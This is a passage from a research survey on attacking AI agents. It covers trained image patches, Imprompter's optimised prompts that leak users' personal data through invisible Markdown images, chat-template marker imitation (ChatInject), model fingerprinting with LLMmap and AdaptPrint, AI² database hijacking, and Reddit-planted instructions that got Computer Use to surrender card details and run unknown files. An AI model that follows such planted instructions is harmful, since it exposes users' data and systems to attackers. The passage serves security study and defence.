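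This matters because an agent's mistakes protect it only until it becomes more capable. Liao and colleagues tested written injections on agents that had to find the malicious page themselves. In 50 cases with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the attack succeeded in half, and the agent got lost or failed to finish the attacker's task in 22. With Claude Opus 4.5, such failures fell to 3 of 46 and the success rate rose to 83%. Claude Opus 4.6 had no such failures, but the success rate fell to 50% because the model recognised the injection in the other 25 cases. The agents in AgentHijack are much smaller, with four to nine billion parameters, and a better agent would presumably make fewer mistakes with windows and the order of actions. It might also be harder to hijack, as the comparison between the two Qwen models suggests.

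### Moving the patch

The researchers ran three controls to check that the trained pattern caused the attacks. Random patches did not reliably make the models produce the target text. Harmless pieces of ordinary web screenshots did not trigger the attack or cause any new kind of failure in the user's jobs. The researchers also placed a trained patch at each point of a three-by-three grid centred on its training position. It produced the target text in 11 of 12 tests at the centre and in none of the 96 tests at the other eight points.

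The last result shows that not just any strange picture would work, but it also makes the attack look harder to carry out. Scientific American reported that Aichberger's patches work anywhere in the frame, but the patch in this test clearly does not. A different window size, zoom level or scroll position could move a patch away from the place where it works. Liu and colleagues controlled both the pages and the machines, so someone posting the same images on a public site would probably succeed less often. However, the attacker could train a patch for many positions at once.

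Han and colleagues did this for a simpler goal, making a web agent select and click the attacker's item on a page. They varied the item's position and neighbours during training. A typical web agent discards the model's explanation and keeps only the command and the number of the chosen element, so Han and colleagues also studied the code that processes the output, traced which parts determine the browser action, and trained their images on those parts. Their attack succeeded in 91.9% of cases on average, measured by the action the browser took. Two earlier image attacks, one of them Chameleon, averaged no more than 17.4% by the same measure.

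These percentages are not comparable with AgentHijack's, because causing one click is much easier than causing a terminal command that takes several steps. Han and colleagues also changed more than one thing, so knowing the parser does not explain all of the improvement. Still, their result suggests that an attacker who can read a public harness's code, and not just learn the names of its actions, can recover much of what a simpler attack loses between the model and the browser.

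### What a strict parser can stop

A harmful action passes the parser if it is well formed. Wu and colleagues found that rule-based parsers stopped none of the attacks that had got past the agent's earlier stages. This is consistent with the losses in AgentHijack, because when the harmful requests, written injections and deceptive pages that Wu and colleagues used succeed, the agent writes the action itself, in the correct format.

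Some harnesses use a second language model instead of fixed rules to turn a description of an action into browser commands. Wu and colleagues found this design in about 16% of the 68 open-source web-agent projects they surveyed. In the two such agents they tested, the second model stopped 27% and 24% of the harmful user requests that reached it, but only 2% and 4% of the attacks from web pages. An attack from a web page usually breaks down into ordinary clicks and form entries, which look harmless one at a time. The second model might help an attacker by repairing malformed commands like those Aguvis's parser rejected, though neither study tested this.

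AgentHijack does not measure what a developer would gain by hiding the action format or the name of the model. Every patch was made for the correct model and format, so there is no comparison with attackers who knew less.

Liu and colleagues propose, but did not test, defences that do not depend on secrecy. The harness would check whether each action fits the user's task, apply special controls to terminal commands, file copying and configuration changes, and ask for confirmation or use a sandbox before anything modifies the system. All four of their harmless jobs needed a terminal, so blocking it outright would have stopped the user's work along with the attack.

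## Imprompter: from open weights to a hosted product

Trained image patches have mostly failed on models the attacker did not have. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, October 2024) reported more success with text. The researchers computed prompts on open-weight models and then used them on two commercial chat agents whose weights they did not have, Mistral's LeChat and the Chinese service ChatGLM. The prompts look like gibberish to a person, but they made both agents send details of the user's conversation to a server the researchers chose.

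### A picture nobody sees

Imprompter gives the hypothetical example of a job applicant who wants help with a cover letter. She finds a promising prompt on a prompt-sharing website, pastes it into LeChat along with her letter and gets an apparently empty reply. By then LeChat has sent her name, phone number, address and email to the attacker.

The attack sends the user's data out through an image written in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. To show an image in a chat product, the model writes the image's web address, and the user's browser fetches the image from that address. If the model includes the user's phone number in the address, the browser sends the number to whoever runs the server. The server returns a single transparent pixel, so the user notices nothing.

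The attack therefore did not depend on Mistral's own format for tool calls. Fu and colleagues list several such formats. For example, Mistral's models write calls in JSON, a common data format, while GLM models write something like a Python function. In both products, however, the researchers could use Markdown, which is public and much the same everywhere, so renaming the tools would not have affected the attack.

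The route was also well known. Four months earlier, Willison (2024), in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, had described the same flaw in Copilot Chat and listed ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and NotebookLM as previous cases. The security firm PromptArmor describes a written injection that made a model put data from a user's uploaded file into the address of an invisible image. According to Willison, in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, the new part of Imprompter was how the researchers disguised the prompt.

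### Optimising text on downloaded weights

The attacker wants one prompt that works on conversations they have never seen. For the simpler version of the attack, which steals keywords, the researchers took 100 real conversations, had the open model pick keywords from each, and wrote out the image address that would leak them. They then searched for the prompt q that made these outputs most likely:

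q* = arg min (1/n) Σⱼ [ −log p(sⱼ* | cⱼ, q) − λ log p(f | cⱼ, q) ]

Here cⱼ is one of the n training conversations, sⱼ* is the output the attacker wants after it, and p is the probability the open model gives to that output. All the target outputs share the fixed opening f, and λ sets how much extra weight f gets. The researchers added this second term because a small mistake in the format stops the attack, whereas a missing keyword only reduces how much data leaks.

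This is a harder target than the fixed programs in the image patch attacks, because the right output differs for each conversation. The prompt has to make the model read the conversation, choose the relevant words and write them in a valid address.

The search is also harder for text than for images. An attacker can adjust a pixel's color in small steps along the gradient, but can only change text by swapping whole tokens. Fu and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to find jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. GCG uses the gradient to estimate the most promising replacements for each token, tries a sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats. In some runs, the researchers also excluded English words to make the result unreadable.

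All this requires the weights of some model, though not necessarily the one in the product. Imprompter used Mistral Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters, and GLM-4-9B, which has nine billion. Each came from the company whose product was the target. Most runs took less than a day, and either model needed only one professional graphics card.

The researchers chose this approach because many products start from an open-weight model. If a company trains such a model further, it adjusts the existing weights, so a strange string of tokens that steers the public version may well steer the product too. If the company runs the public version unchanged, the string only has to work with the product's own instructions and interface.

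LeChat's hosted model may have been close to the public Nemo model. Fu and colleagues did not know its exact weights, but they label their LeChat results "Nemo" and assumed that the two models were not very different. They suspected a larger difference between ChatGLM and GLM-4-9B, so ChatGLM is a better test of whether the attack transfers.

### What the two products leaked

The more serious version of the attack targets personal data. The researchers tested it on 25 conversations about job, visa and other applications, with invented details replacing those the dataset's makers had removed. They tried each prompt once per conversation on the products and also tested a plain-English prompt.

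In the table, precision is the share of leaked items that were personal data, and recall is the share of the conversation's personal data that leaked. Both cover only cases where the agent wrote a valid image address.

| Prompt | Tested on | Valid address | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed on Mistral Nemo | Mistral Nemo, run locally | 100% | 79.8% | 47.0% |
| Computed on Mistral Nemo | LeChat | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% |
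| Plain English | LeChat | 44% | 80.2% | 48.2% |
| Computed on GLM-4-9B, prompt A | GLM-4-9B, run locally | 92.0% | 48.1% | 22.0% |
| Computed on GLM-4-9B, prompt A | ChatGLM | 96% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computed on GLM-4-9B, prompt B | GLM-4-9B, run locally | 90.1% | 39.3% | 16.8% |
| Computed on GLM-4-9B, prompt B | ChatGLM | 92% | 34.7% | 63.0% |
| Plain English | ChatGLM | 40% | 89.1% | 48.1% |

The paper's abstract gives the LeChat attack a success rate of "nearly 80%", which is hard to reconcile with these results. The closest figure is the 79.8% precision on the local copy of Nemo. On LeChat itself, the agent wrote a valid address in all 25 conversations, about 70% of what it leaked was personal data, and it leaked about 41% of the personal data available. The precision figures slightly understate the attack's success, because the prompt also included a request for some context, such as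 the purpose of an application, and the researchers counted that context as an error when the agent leaked it.

The plain English prompt worked in 11 of the 25 LeChat conversations, and when it worked, it leaked slightly more than the computed prompt. Multiplying the rate of valid addresses by the recall gives an overall leak of about 41% of the personal data for the computed prompt and about 21% for the plain one, so having the weights of a related model roughly doubled the amount leaked. Computing the prompt from those weights also made it unreadable, which matters if a person has to be persuaded to paste it.

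Even this may overstate the advantage, because the result depends on how good the English prompt was. In local tests on GLM-4-9B, one handwritten prompt that asked for keywords never produced a valid image address, while another that asked for personal data did so 52% of the time. An attacker who kept rewording the English prompt might have narrowed the gap.

On ChatGLM, prompt A nearly always produced a valid address but leaked nothing useful, because the agent kept sending the same term from the prompt itself. Prompt B did much better on ChatGLM than on GLM-4-9B, the model used to compute it. Fu and colleagues suspect that the model behind ChatGLM was much larger than GLM-4-9B and substantially different. If so, the prompts still triggered the right format on a fairly different model, but they didn't reliably select the right content. This would be a minor obstacle for an attacker, who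 could try both prompts on their own account and keep the one that worked.

Fu and colleagues also tested the keyword attack on 98 ordinary conversations. LeChat wrote a valid address in 84.7% of them and ChatGLM in 99.0%, compared with about 90% for each prompt in local tests. Precision fell from 87.2% to 70.1% on LeChat and from 77.1% to 62.5% on ChatGLM. They attribute this to the products' replies, which often contained code blocks or search results that the training conversations lacked.

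### Four days to a repair

Fu and colleagues reported the flaw to Mistral on 9 September 2024. The company rated it medium severity and four days later stopped LeChat from displaying images hosted elsewhere. The researchers confirmed that this worked. They contacted the ChatGLM team on 18 September, but that team had only just begun working on the problem when the researchers wrote the paper.

Mistral's *Changelog* notes that users had to paste the prompt themselves and give the model personal data, and that the attack affected no users. This fairly describes the experiments, in which the prompt took the place of the user's own message. Fu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also hide a prompt in a web page or email for the agent to read, but they did not test this, and an agent might give such text less weight than a request from its user. However, 0DIN's *Mistral LeChat Data Exfiltration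 via Email Embedded Indirect Prompt Injection*, whose summary gives no date, describes a separate flaw that required no pasting and let commands in an email send a user's conversation data and IP address to an attacker.

Mistral's repair stopped the browser from fetching the image, though Nemo would presumably still write the address. Because the repair does not depend on hiding the model or making it harder to fool, it works equally well against a computed prompt and a plain one, and it would keep working if the attacker had LeChat's exact weights. Meta's assistant already removed web addresses from its model's output, so Fu and colleagues had to build their own agent to test Llama 3.1.

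Blocking external images doesn't prevent every data leak from a chat product. According to the security firm Checkmarx, Google's Gemini does not display external images but remains open to attacks that require one click from the user. Blocking images still helps because the attacker then needs the user's cooperation.

The researchers also considered filtering out prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model. Ordinary prose scores below 10 on Llama 3.1 70B, while the prompt used on LeChat scored 7,489. A filter would have easily caught that prompt, but the researchers doubt that filtering would be reliable, because earlier work has found disguised prompts with low perplexity and harmless prompts with high perplexity.

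### Images that work on one model only

Fu and colleagues also trained six images on PaliGemma, an open model from Google with three billion parameters. The images produced valid tool calls in 82% to 88% of local tests. The researchers found no commercial agent suitable for testing whether the images transferred, so Imprompter provides evidence of transfer only for text.

Other researchers had looked that summer for adversarial images that transfer between models, without much success. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) worked with more than 40 open VLMs, training images to make a model comply with harmful requests and using Claude 3 Opus to score the replies. Every image worked on the model it was trained on, usually within 500 steps. In the main tests, no image trained on a single model worked on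 another, even when the two models shared a vision component or language model. An image trained on eight models at once took no longer to train and worked on all eight, but failed on every model outside the group.

The researchers then trained an image on one of four nearly identical VLMs, which shared the same starting weights and some training data. On the other three, the image raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original. They also tested an image on later versions of the model it was made for. After the model had two more passes through the same training data, the score was down to about 40%, not far above the 30% it reached without an attack.

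So a company that takes an open VLM and trains it further may become much less exposed to image attacks without trying, but it can't count on this. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained an image on eight models closely related to a target, it usually worked nearly as well against the target as an image trained on the target itself. An attacker could make such models from a public one but would have to guess roughly how the company had trained its own. The image trained on all eight failed against only one target, whose connector, the part that passes information from the vision component to the language model, had been trained differently.

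Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, compared image and text jailbreaks. They computed both on Chameleon-7B, an open model from Meta, and tried them on two other models. The table shows the best result for each, out of 80 harmful requests that they had not used in training.

| Tested on | No attack | Best image | Best text |
|---|---|---|---|
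| Chameleon-7B, the original model | 2.5% | 72.5% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6, a different design | 8.8% | 10.0% | 41.3% |
| Chameleon-30B, a larger relative | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% |

Images did better than text on the original model but were ineffective on the others. On LLaVA, they raised the score from 8.8% to 10.0%, a difference of one request. Text transferred better, but not reliably. The best text prompt was trained on ten requests, while one trained on twenty scored 7.5% on LLaVA, slightly below the 8.8% with no attack.

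Text also transferred less well to the larger Chameleon than to the unrelated model. Chameleon-30B refused 98.8% of the requests without an attack, and Rando and colleagues found that Chameleon models often refuse harmless requests too. How often a model refuses may therefore affect transfer as much as its family does. Prompts like Imprompter's, which produce an image address, might be refused less often because the output doesn't look harmful.

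The image results also warrant caution because the researchers trained their images through an approximation. Chameleon converts images into tokens, which blocks the gradient, and the approximation stood in for this step. In a related test, one type of image scored 70.0% with the approximation and 0.0% when the same model processed the image normally, so it was unlikely to work on another model. But a second type still scored 47.5% without the approximation, and it did not transfer either.

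### Why text might travel better

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an attacker simply has too much freedom when designing an image. A text attack with 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 allows

160,000²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁰⁴

possible prompts. Their images had 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, and each value could take 256 levels, so the number of possible images has nearly 1.9 million digits. Among so many images there are probably a great many that would work on any given model, and the search stops at one that exploits that model's peculiarities. This would explain why eight models were as easy to fool as one, and why adding models to the group did not help with models outside it.

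The connector may be another reason that images transfer less well than text. Each VLM of the common type has its own connector, so the same image reaches each language model in a different form, while text bypasses the connector. The model that resisted attacks built on eight related models supports this explanation, but Chameleon suggests that it is incomplete. Chameleon has no connector because it turns images and text into the same kind of token, yet images still did not transfer from it. The number of choices may matter more for Chameleon, since an image takes up 1,024 tokens and the text attack only 20.

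Text prompts may also keep some meaning. Fu and colleagues started their search from a rough description of what they wanted, and they say that in hindsight the finished prompt for LeChat seems to hint at its purpose. Two models trained on similar text could both pick up such traces. If so, the prompt works partly as an ordinary instruction in disguise, which makes its success on another model less surprising.

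All of these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and most measured jailbreaks, which are easier than agent attacks in one respect. Once a jailbroken model starts to comply, it can continue in its own words, whereas an agent has to write an action exactly. Aichberger and colleagues' patch failed on a fourth Llama model, which fits the pattern for images. Han and colleagues are an exception, since they partly succeeded in 2026 with models they had not trained on, but a click requires much less precision than a program. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out transferable images and said that a better search might find them.

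Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that text jailbreaks from open models worked even on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, closed models with no public relative. Meade and colleagues disputed in 2024 that such prompts are universal. Text attacks can probably transfer to unrelated models, but unreliably, and testing is needed to know whether they work on today's closed models.

### A hidden name and private weights

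A company that runs an open model, or a lightly modified one, gains little by concealing which model it is. Computing a prompt for each popular family takes about a day, and an attacker with an ordinary account can check which prompt works. The attacker may also be able to identify the model from its answers. Concealment would help more against image attacks, because an image made for the wrong model usually doesn't work, but the protection would last only until the attacker found the right model.

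A model with no public relative is better protected because an attacker has no weights with which to compute a gradient. Knowing that ChatGPT runs on GPT models, for example, does not provide them. Fu and colleagues accept that their attack may not transfer to such a model, and they expect computing a comparable prompt from the model's replies alone to be extremely challenging. But some makers of closed models also publish smaller open ones, and none of these studies tested whether a prompt computed on, say, an open Google model would work on Gemini.

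Keeping the weights private makes it harder to compute an unreadable prompt or a trained image, but an attacker can still ask in plain English, which worked in a good share of the conversations on both products.

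## Finding out a hidden agent's model and actions from outside

A company can decline to say which model its agent runs on, but anyone who uses the agent sees its answers, and models differ in their phrasing, refusals and mistakes. Researchers use these differences to identify hidden models, a technique called fingerprinting. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) usually needed only eight questions to do this. Fingerprinting does not reveal an agent's action format, but outsiders have other ways to learn about it.

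### Eight questions

LLMmap sends questions to an application that contains a language model and identifies the model from the answers. It is named after Nmap, a program that identifies a computer's operating system by sending it odd network packets and examining the response. The attacker sees only the application's text output and doesn't know its system prompt, how random its output is, or whether it adds retrieved documents or reasoning instructions to the prompt.

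A good question gets different answers from different models, but much the same answer from one model in every configuration. Pasquini and colleagues therefore look for a question q for which

E[d(Mᵥ(q), Mᵥ′(q))] is large and E[d(s(Mᵥ(q)), s′(Mᵥ(q)))] is small

where v and v′ are two model versions, s and s′ are two configurations, d measures how far apart two answers are, and E is the average over many such pairs. The researchers collected about 50 promising questions and added them to the set one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved accuracy, until they had eight.

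| Kind of question | Example | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who created the model | Models often answer wrongly, but in their own consistent way |
| Training details | The size of the training data, or its cut-off date | Models tend to make up different answers |
| Harmful request | How to build a bomb | Each model words its refusal differently |
| Controversial topic | Whether climate change is a pressing issue | Safety training keeps the answer similar in every configuration |
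| Mixed languages | A greeting in French, English and Spanish | Models differ in which language they reply in |

Asking for the model's name is unreliable. Few of the models tested answered correctly, and most of those gave only their model family. A developer can also put a false name in the system prompt. Some models had been trained on the output of others, so OpenChat 3.5, for example, identified itself as ChatGPT. However, a consistent wrong answer identifies a model as well as a right one. Three of the eight questions also include a command to ignore earlier instructions, which makes the answer depend less on the system prompt.

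LLMmap converts each question and answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then passes all eight pairs to a small neural network. One version of this network classifies the model as one of a fixed list of 42. Another produces a signature of 384 numbers and finds the closest match in a database, so users can add new models without retraining the network.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the network with system prompts and settings they had not used in training. The fixed-list version was right 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% with three, compared with 2.4% for random guessing. It did worst on Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mostly because it confused the model with a fine-tuned version.

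The researchers also ran a complete attack on a local copy of HuggingChat, an open-source chat application that can search the web. LLMmap correctly identified the model as a version of Microsoft's open Phi-3. The researchers downloaded that model, used its weights to compute a text that would make it follow planted instructions, and put the text on a simulated web page. The application then recommended an invented cryptocurrency to the user. Because most of the work was done on the downloaded model, the application's owner had little chance to notice the attack.

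### New and modified models

The signature version of LLMmap was 91% accurate on models included in its training. Accuracy fell to 81% for models that were left out of training and only had their signatures added to the database, and it was about the same for ten other models, most of them newer. If the database has no signature for a model, LLMmap can only try to detect that the model is unknown. A separate classifier did this with 82% accuracy in a test where half the cases were unknown.

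Fine-tuning can change a fingerprint considerably. Pasquini and colleagues compared five modified versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the original. A version trained to stop refusing harmful requests was the closest, because it still answered most other questions in the same way. A medical version was the furthest, and its answers now named OpenAI as its developer.

*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to try to trace 22 models to their parent models. The correct parent was LLMmap's first choice in only five cases and among its first three in 11. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang et al., 2026) reports better results on this kind of problem by making small changes to each question and comparing how the two models' answers change. Still, a company that heavily modifies an open model probably hides its origin better than one that only omits the name from its documentation. The modification may also weaken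 attacks built on the original model.

### Long prompts and suspicious questions

LLMmap's questions would look strange in a chat with a shopping assistant, and a filter might block them. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) designed a method that uses only questions about the service's own subject. They tested it on 12 models, each with 18 system prompts, and ran LLMmap for comparison.

| Test | LLMmap | AdaptPrint |
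|---|---|---|
| Correct first guess among 27 models | 36.6% | 80.6% |
| Correct first guess among 12 models | 57.4% | 87.0% |
| Questions flagged as prompt injection | 3 of 8 | 0 of 48 |
| Questions flagged as jailbreaks | 4 of 8 | 0 of 48 |
| Questions flagged as off-topic | 133 of 144 | 3 of 54 |

AdaptPrint has another language model write a question that suits the service, such as one about choosing between products with different strengths. It then compares the service with each candidate model in the following ways:

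- It asks the candidate the same question and compares the two answers.
- It gives the candidate the beginning of the service's answer and compares the candidate's continuation with the rest of the original.
- It gives the candidate the whole exchange, asks both the candidate and the service a follow-up question, and compares their answers.

The last two comparisons rely on a model's tendency to continue its own text much as it did before. They also reduce the influence of the hidden system prompt, because the service's long answer gives each candidate much more context than a short question does. AdaptPrint adds up the similarities in meaning and wording and guesses the candidate with the highest total.

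AdaptPrint's first guess at the model was right 56% to 66% of the time with one starting question and 80.6% of the time with three. Three starting questions require six messages to the service, and identifying one model cost about four US cents on average. AdaptPrint also traced two fine-tuned models to their parent in eight of 12 tests.

AdaptPrint's developers reported these figures and ran nearly all the tests on services they had set up themselves. The one outside service was a programming chatbot on the website Poe that was openly described as using GPT-4o mini. AdaptPrint identified it correctly, but one success is not enough to estimate its accuracy on commercial products. The method also needs access to the correct model for comparison, so it could not identify a company's private model unless outsiders could query that model elsewhere.

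### Hiding the fingerprint

Pasquini and colleagues tested a defence that scans an application's replies for model names, company names and common refusal phrases. If it finds one, it sends the user a fixed sentence or an answer from a randomly chosen model instead. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but when they replaced the affected questions with other kinds of questions, accuracy returned to about its previous level.

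LLMmap was also tested with 30 prompts chosen at random from a public collection of everyday tasks, such as suggesting a film or explaining why self-care matters, and it reached about 90% accuracy when given enough of them. A developer can't block such questions without also blocking ordinary users, and limiting the number of questions per user helps little because eight are usually enough.

Switching between models would make a service's models harder to identify, because AdaptPrint assumes that the same model answers every question. Its developers didn't test this. They expect a service that chooses models by subject to send related questions to the same model, so switching at random might hide the models better.

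A developer could also train one model to imitate another. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, describe how a dishonest provider could cheaply fine-tune a weak model to pass for the expensive one customers paid for. They report that the fine-tuned model consistently fooled common fingerprinting methods and remained useful for other work. The same technique might disguise an agent's model. However, the provider in their study knows what kinds of questions to expect, and their mathematical analysis suggests that small adjustments cannot make a weak model match a stronger one on every input. So someone who asks questions the provider did not expect might still detect the disguise.

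If a public product is built on a well-known model, an outsider can probably identify the model with modest effort.

### Prompts, tool definitions and client code

The fingerprinting methods above identify an agent's model but not its tools. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that LLMmap could be extended to list the functions an agent can call, but leave this to future work.

The tool definitions are in the model's prompt, so an outsider can try to get the model to repeat them. The answer may be partly made up, as can a model's answer about its own name. Tool names that recur across several separate conversations are more likely to be real, and a harmless request that uses one of the tools can provide further evidence.

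People also share system prompts they have found or written. Li and colleagues took ten of their test prompts from public collections on GitHub, covering services such as coding, shopping and medical diagnosis. An attacker may find a closed agent's instructions there without questioning the agent. However, some of the prompts may not be leaks, since developers may have published their own.

Client code can become public by accident, as Claude Code's did in March 2026. Nobody had to trick the model, so a stricter system prompt would not have prevented the leak. Even without a leak, someone who runs a harness on their own computer may be able to record the requests it sends to the model, including the standing instructions and tool definitions.

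### Learning about actions from the agent's database

*Towards Hijacking the Actions of Large Language Model-based Applications* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies applications that search a private database and add the passages they find to the prompt. Its attack, AI², uses these passages to make the application take harmful actions without openly asking for them. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only send text and may know none, part or all of the application's design.

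The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker asks questions that lead the application to reveal passages related to the action they want. For an assistant that writes database queries, these might explain how to change or delete records.
2. The attacker writes a harmless-looking request that tells the model to build its instructions from the passages it retrieves. They add a computed string of text so that the database search returns the right ones.
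3. The attacker sends the request. The filter finds nothing harmful in it because the harmful part comes from the database.

Zhang and colleagues compare this to return-oriented programming, a technique in which an attacker makes a program run pieces of code already in its memory rather than supplying new code.

In tests on code generators, medical assistants and assistants that write database queries, AI² succeeded in 84.3% of cases on average, and in 99.7% in the best setting. The paper gives two different averages for how often it got past common safety filters, 92.7% and 99.35%. It got past more specialised defences 59.45% of the time.

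These results count harmful actions that the model wrote, not actions that software carried out. The researchers excluded execution because it depends on the tools connected to each application. AgentHijack later showed that many actions can fail between the model's output and the intended result. AI² dates from 2024, so its success rates may not apply to current models.

Even so, the first stage is a problem for any developer who relies on secrecy. The developer can hide the database, but the application must read from it to help users, and a user may be able to get the application to repeat what it reads. The attacker also doesn't need to learn the exact action format, because the model writes the action.

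### What a model family reveals

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) showed that an attacker who knows only the name of a model family can attack an agent by imitating the markers of that family's chat template. This works because chat models learn to give system and user messages more authority than text returned by a tool.

AgentDojo and InjecAgent are benchmarks that test whether planted instructions can make an agent misuse its tools. The imitation markers raised the average attack success rate from 5.2% to 32.1% on AgentDojo and from 15.1% to 45.9% on InjecAgent. A longer version that added an invented conversation between the user and the assistant reached 52.3% on InjecAgent.

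Chang and colleagues also tried each family's markers on other models. The table gives success rates on AgentDojo. The last column shows the best result with another model's markers and their source.

| Target | Plain text | Its own markers | Best markers from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 17.5% | 54.8% | 47.0% (Kimi-K2) |
| GPT-oss | 0.3% | 51.4% | 10.8% (Qwen-3) |
| Llama-4 | 1.0% | 19.0% | 11.6% (Qwen-3) |
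| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 3.3% (Llama-4) |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | 15.5% (Qwen-3) |
| Grok-2 | 6.2% | 19.3% | 6.7% (Qwen-3) |
| GPT-4o | 6.4% | Not public | 40.1% (GPT-oss) |
| Grok-3 | 8.2% | Not public | 37.0% (Grok-2) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 8.2% | Not public | 10.3% (Gemma-3) |

Knowing the model family matters a lot for GPT-oss and GLM-4.5, but less for Qwen-3, because Kimi-K2's markers are similar to Qwen-3's. For each of the three closed models, the best markers came from an open model by the same company. An attacker who knows only that an agent runs on a GPT model can therefore make a good guess at which markers to use. Gemma's markers gave very little advantage on Gemini in this benchmark, but on InjecAgent they raised the success rate from 1.4% to 20.2%.

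*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) compared several prompt injections on AgentDojo but did not test ChatInject on Gemini-2.5-Flash, because the original ChatInject study had not provided the role markers the attack needed. This omission shows that secret markers can hinder an attack. It does not show that Gemini resists ChatInject, since Lee and colleagues did not try Gemma's markers instead.

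An attacker who doesn't know the model's family can include markers from several families in the same text. Chang and colleagues tested this on Qwen-3, GPT-oss and Llama-4. It worked better than plain text on all three, and the results varied less than when they picked one family's markers at random.

An exact-match filter that removes known markers from tool output is easy to get around. The attack still did better than plain text when the researchers randomly altered 10% of the characters in the markers. General prompt-injection filters reduced the attack's success, but they often removed the whole tool output, which stopped the agent from finishing the user's task.

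### Four possible models

An invented example shows how much fingerprinting can help. Suppose an agent runs on one of four models, all equally likely. An attack works 90% of the time on three of them and never on the fourth. Before fingerprinting, the expected success rate is

(3/4 × 0.9) + (1/4 × 0) = 0.675

The expected success rate rises to 0.9 if fingerprinting reveals one of the three covered models and falls to zero if it reveals the fourth. The average over the four possibilities is still 0.675, so fingerprinting helps only if the attacker acts on the result, for example by building a new attack for the uncovered model or choosing another target. If the new attack also had a success rate of 0.9, the attacker could expect that rate whichever model the agent used.

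Fingerprinting helps an attacker more when they can use only one model-specific attack. Guessing at random among four models gives an expected success rate of 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.225, while knowing the right model raises it to 0.9.

The gain is smaller if the fingerprint may be wrong. Suppose it is right 80% of the time and the errors are spread evenly over the other three models. If it names a covered model, the chance that the agent uses a covered model is 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2, or about 0.933. The expected success rate of the original attack is then 0.933 × 0.9 = 0.84, still well above 0.675, so an attacker doesn't need a perfect method.

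### Attackers who never see a reply

LLMmap, AdaptPrint and AI² all require someone to send messages and read the replies. Many prompt injections involve a weaker attacker, who can only plant content and wait. Chang et al. and Lee et al. both assume that this attacker cannot see the system prompt.

For a public product, the difference may not matter much, because the attacker can open their own account, use it to identify the model, and then plant content for other users' agents. This works if the other users have the same model, but may fail if the product lets them choose a model or switches models automatically.

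A company's private agent is harder to investigate. An outsider who can email it but never gets a reply has no answers to compare, so they cannot fingerprint the model. A planted instruction could tell the agent to contact the attacker's server, but the attacker would get that feedback only if the agent followed the instruction. Until then, they could guess the model family, include several sets of markers, or write the instruction in plain language and hope it works on any model.

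## Attacks on commercial agents that need no inside knowledge

An attacker who can't identify an agent's model or see its prompt can still leave instructions where the agent will read them. In February 2025, Li and colleagues did this to two commercial web agents, Anthropic's Computer Use and MultiOn. They wrote that their attacks "require no understanding of machine learning".

### Reddit posts for an invented refrigerator

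The researchers invented a smart refrigerator, built a shop page for it and wrote Reddit posts that pointed to the page. They chose an obscure product so that they would not disrupt real shoppers' searches. Each post told the agent to continue the user's request on the other site, and the page there asked for what the attacker wanted. This kept the harmful instructions off Reddit, where moderators might have removed them. The researchers varied the page to try other attacks, with these results for Computer Use:

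| What the attacker's page asked for | How the agent reached it | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| The user's card number and address | Reddit post | 10 of 10 |
| The user's card number and address | Direct link | 0 of 10 |
| Downloading and running an unknown file | Reddit post | 10 of 10 |
| Sending a phishing email from the user's account | Reddit post | 10 of 10 |

Such attacks also worked on MultiOn in early experiments, but its makers disabled the product before the researchers began recording success rates, so all the rates come from one agent. Ten trials is also a small sample, since an attack that works 75% of the time would succeed in all ten about 6% of the time. Each trial started with the agent already viewing the attacker's post, so the results don't show how often an ordinary user's agent would find one.

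Li and colleagues attribute the direct link's failure to the trust that agents place in established platforms. But the Reddit post also told the agent that the other site was the place to complete the user's request, and the direct link came without that text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of Reddit's reputation from the effect of the text. The simplest posts, with no pictures and little justification for visiting the site, worked best.

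The researchers also planted one document in a database of more than 10,000 chemical recipes and wrote in it that its method for making a certain substance was the best. PaperQA, an agent that searches scientific papers, retrieved that document in all 100 trials when asked for the best method. The trials measured only retrieval, but the attacker again needed no knowledge of the model.

### Why plain instructions need neither weights nor format

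Unlike a trained image patch, a plain-language attack does not depend on one exact output. In the notation used earlier, its chance of success at a given step is

p(success) = Σ p(y | prompt, planted text), summed over every output y for which the action P(y) serves the attacker

Renaming the agent's tools changes which outputs y belong in the sum, but the valid names are still in the model's prompt, so the attacker doesn't need to know them. The attacker doesn't need the weights either, because the attack relies only on the model's training to follow written instructions, and all these agents need that training to be useful.

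The attacker still needs some idea of what the agent can do and what data it holds, though a product's advertising often reveals this. A page that asks for a card number can get one only from an agent that has it, and Li and colleagues had put the card details and email login in Computer Use's system prompt. The phishing page also explained which parts of Gmail to click, which required knowledge of a public website but not of the agent's action scheme.

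### Learning from the agent's answers

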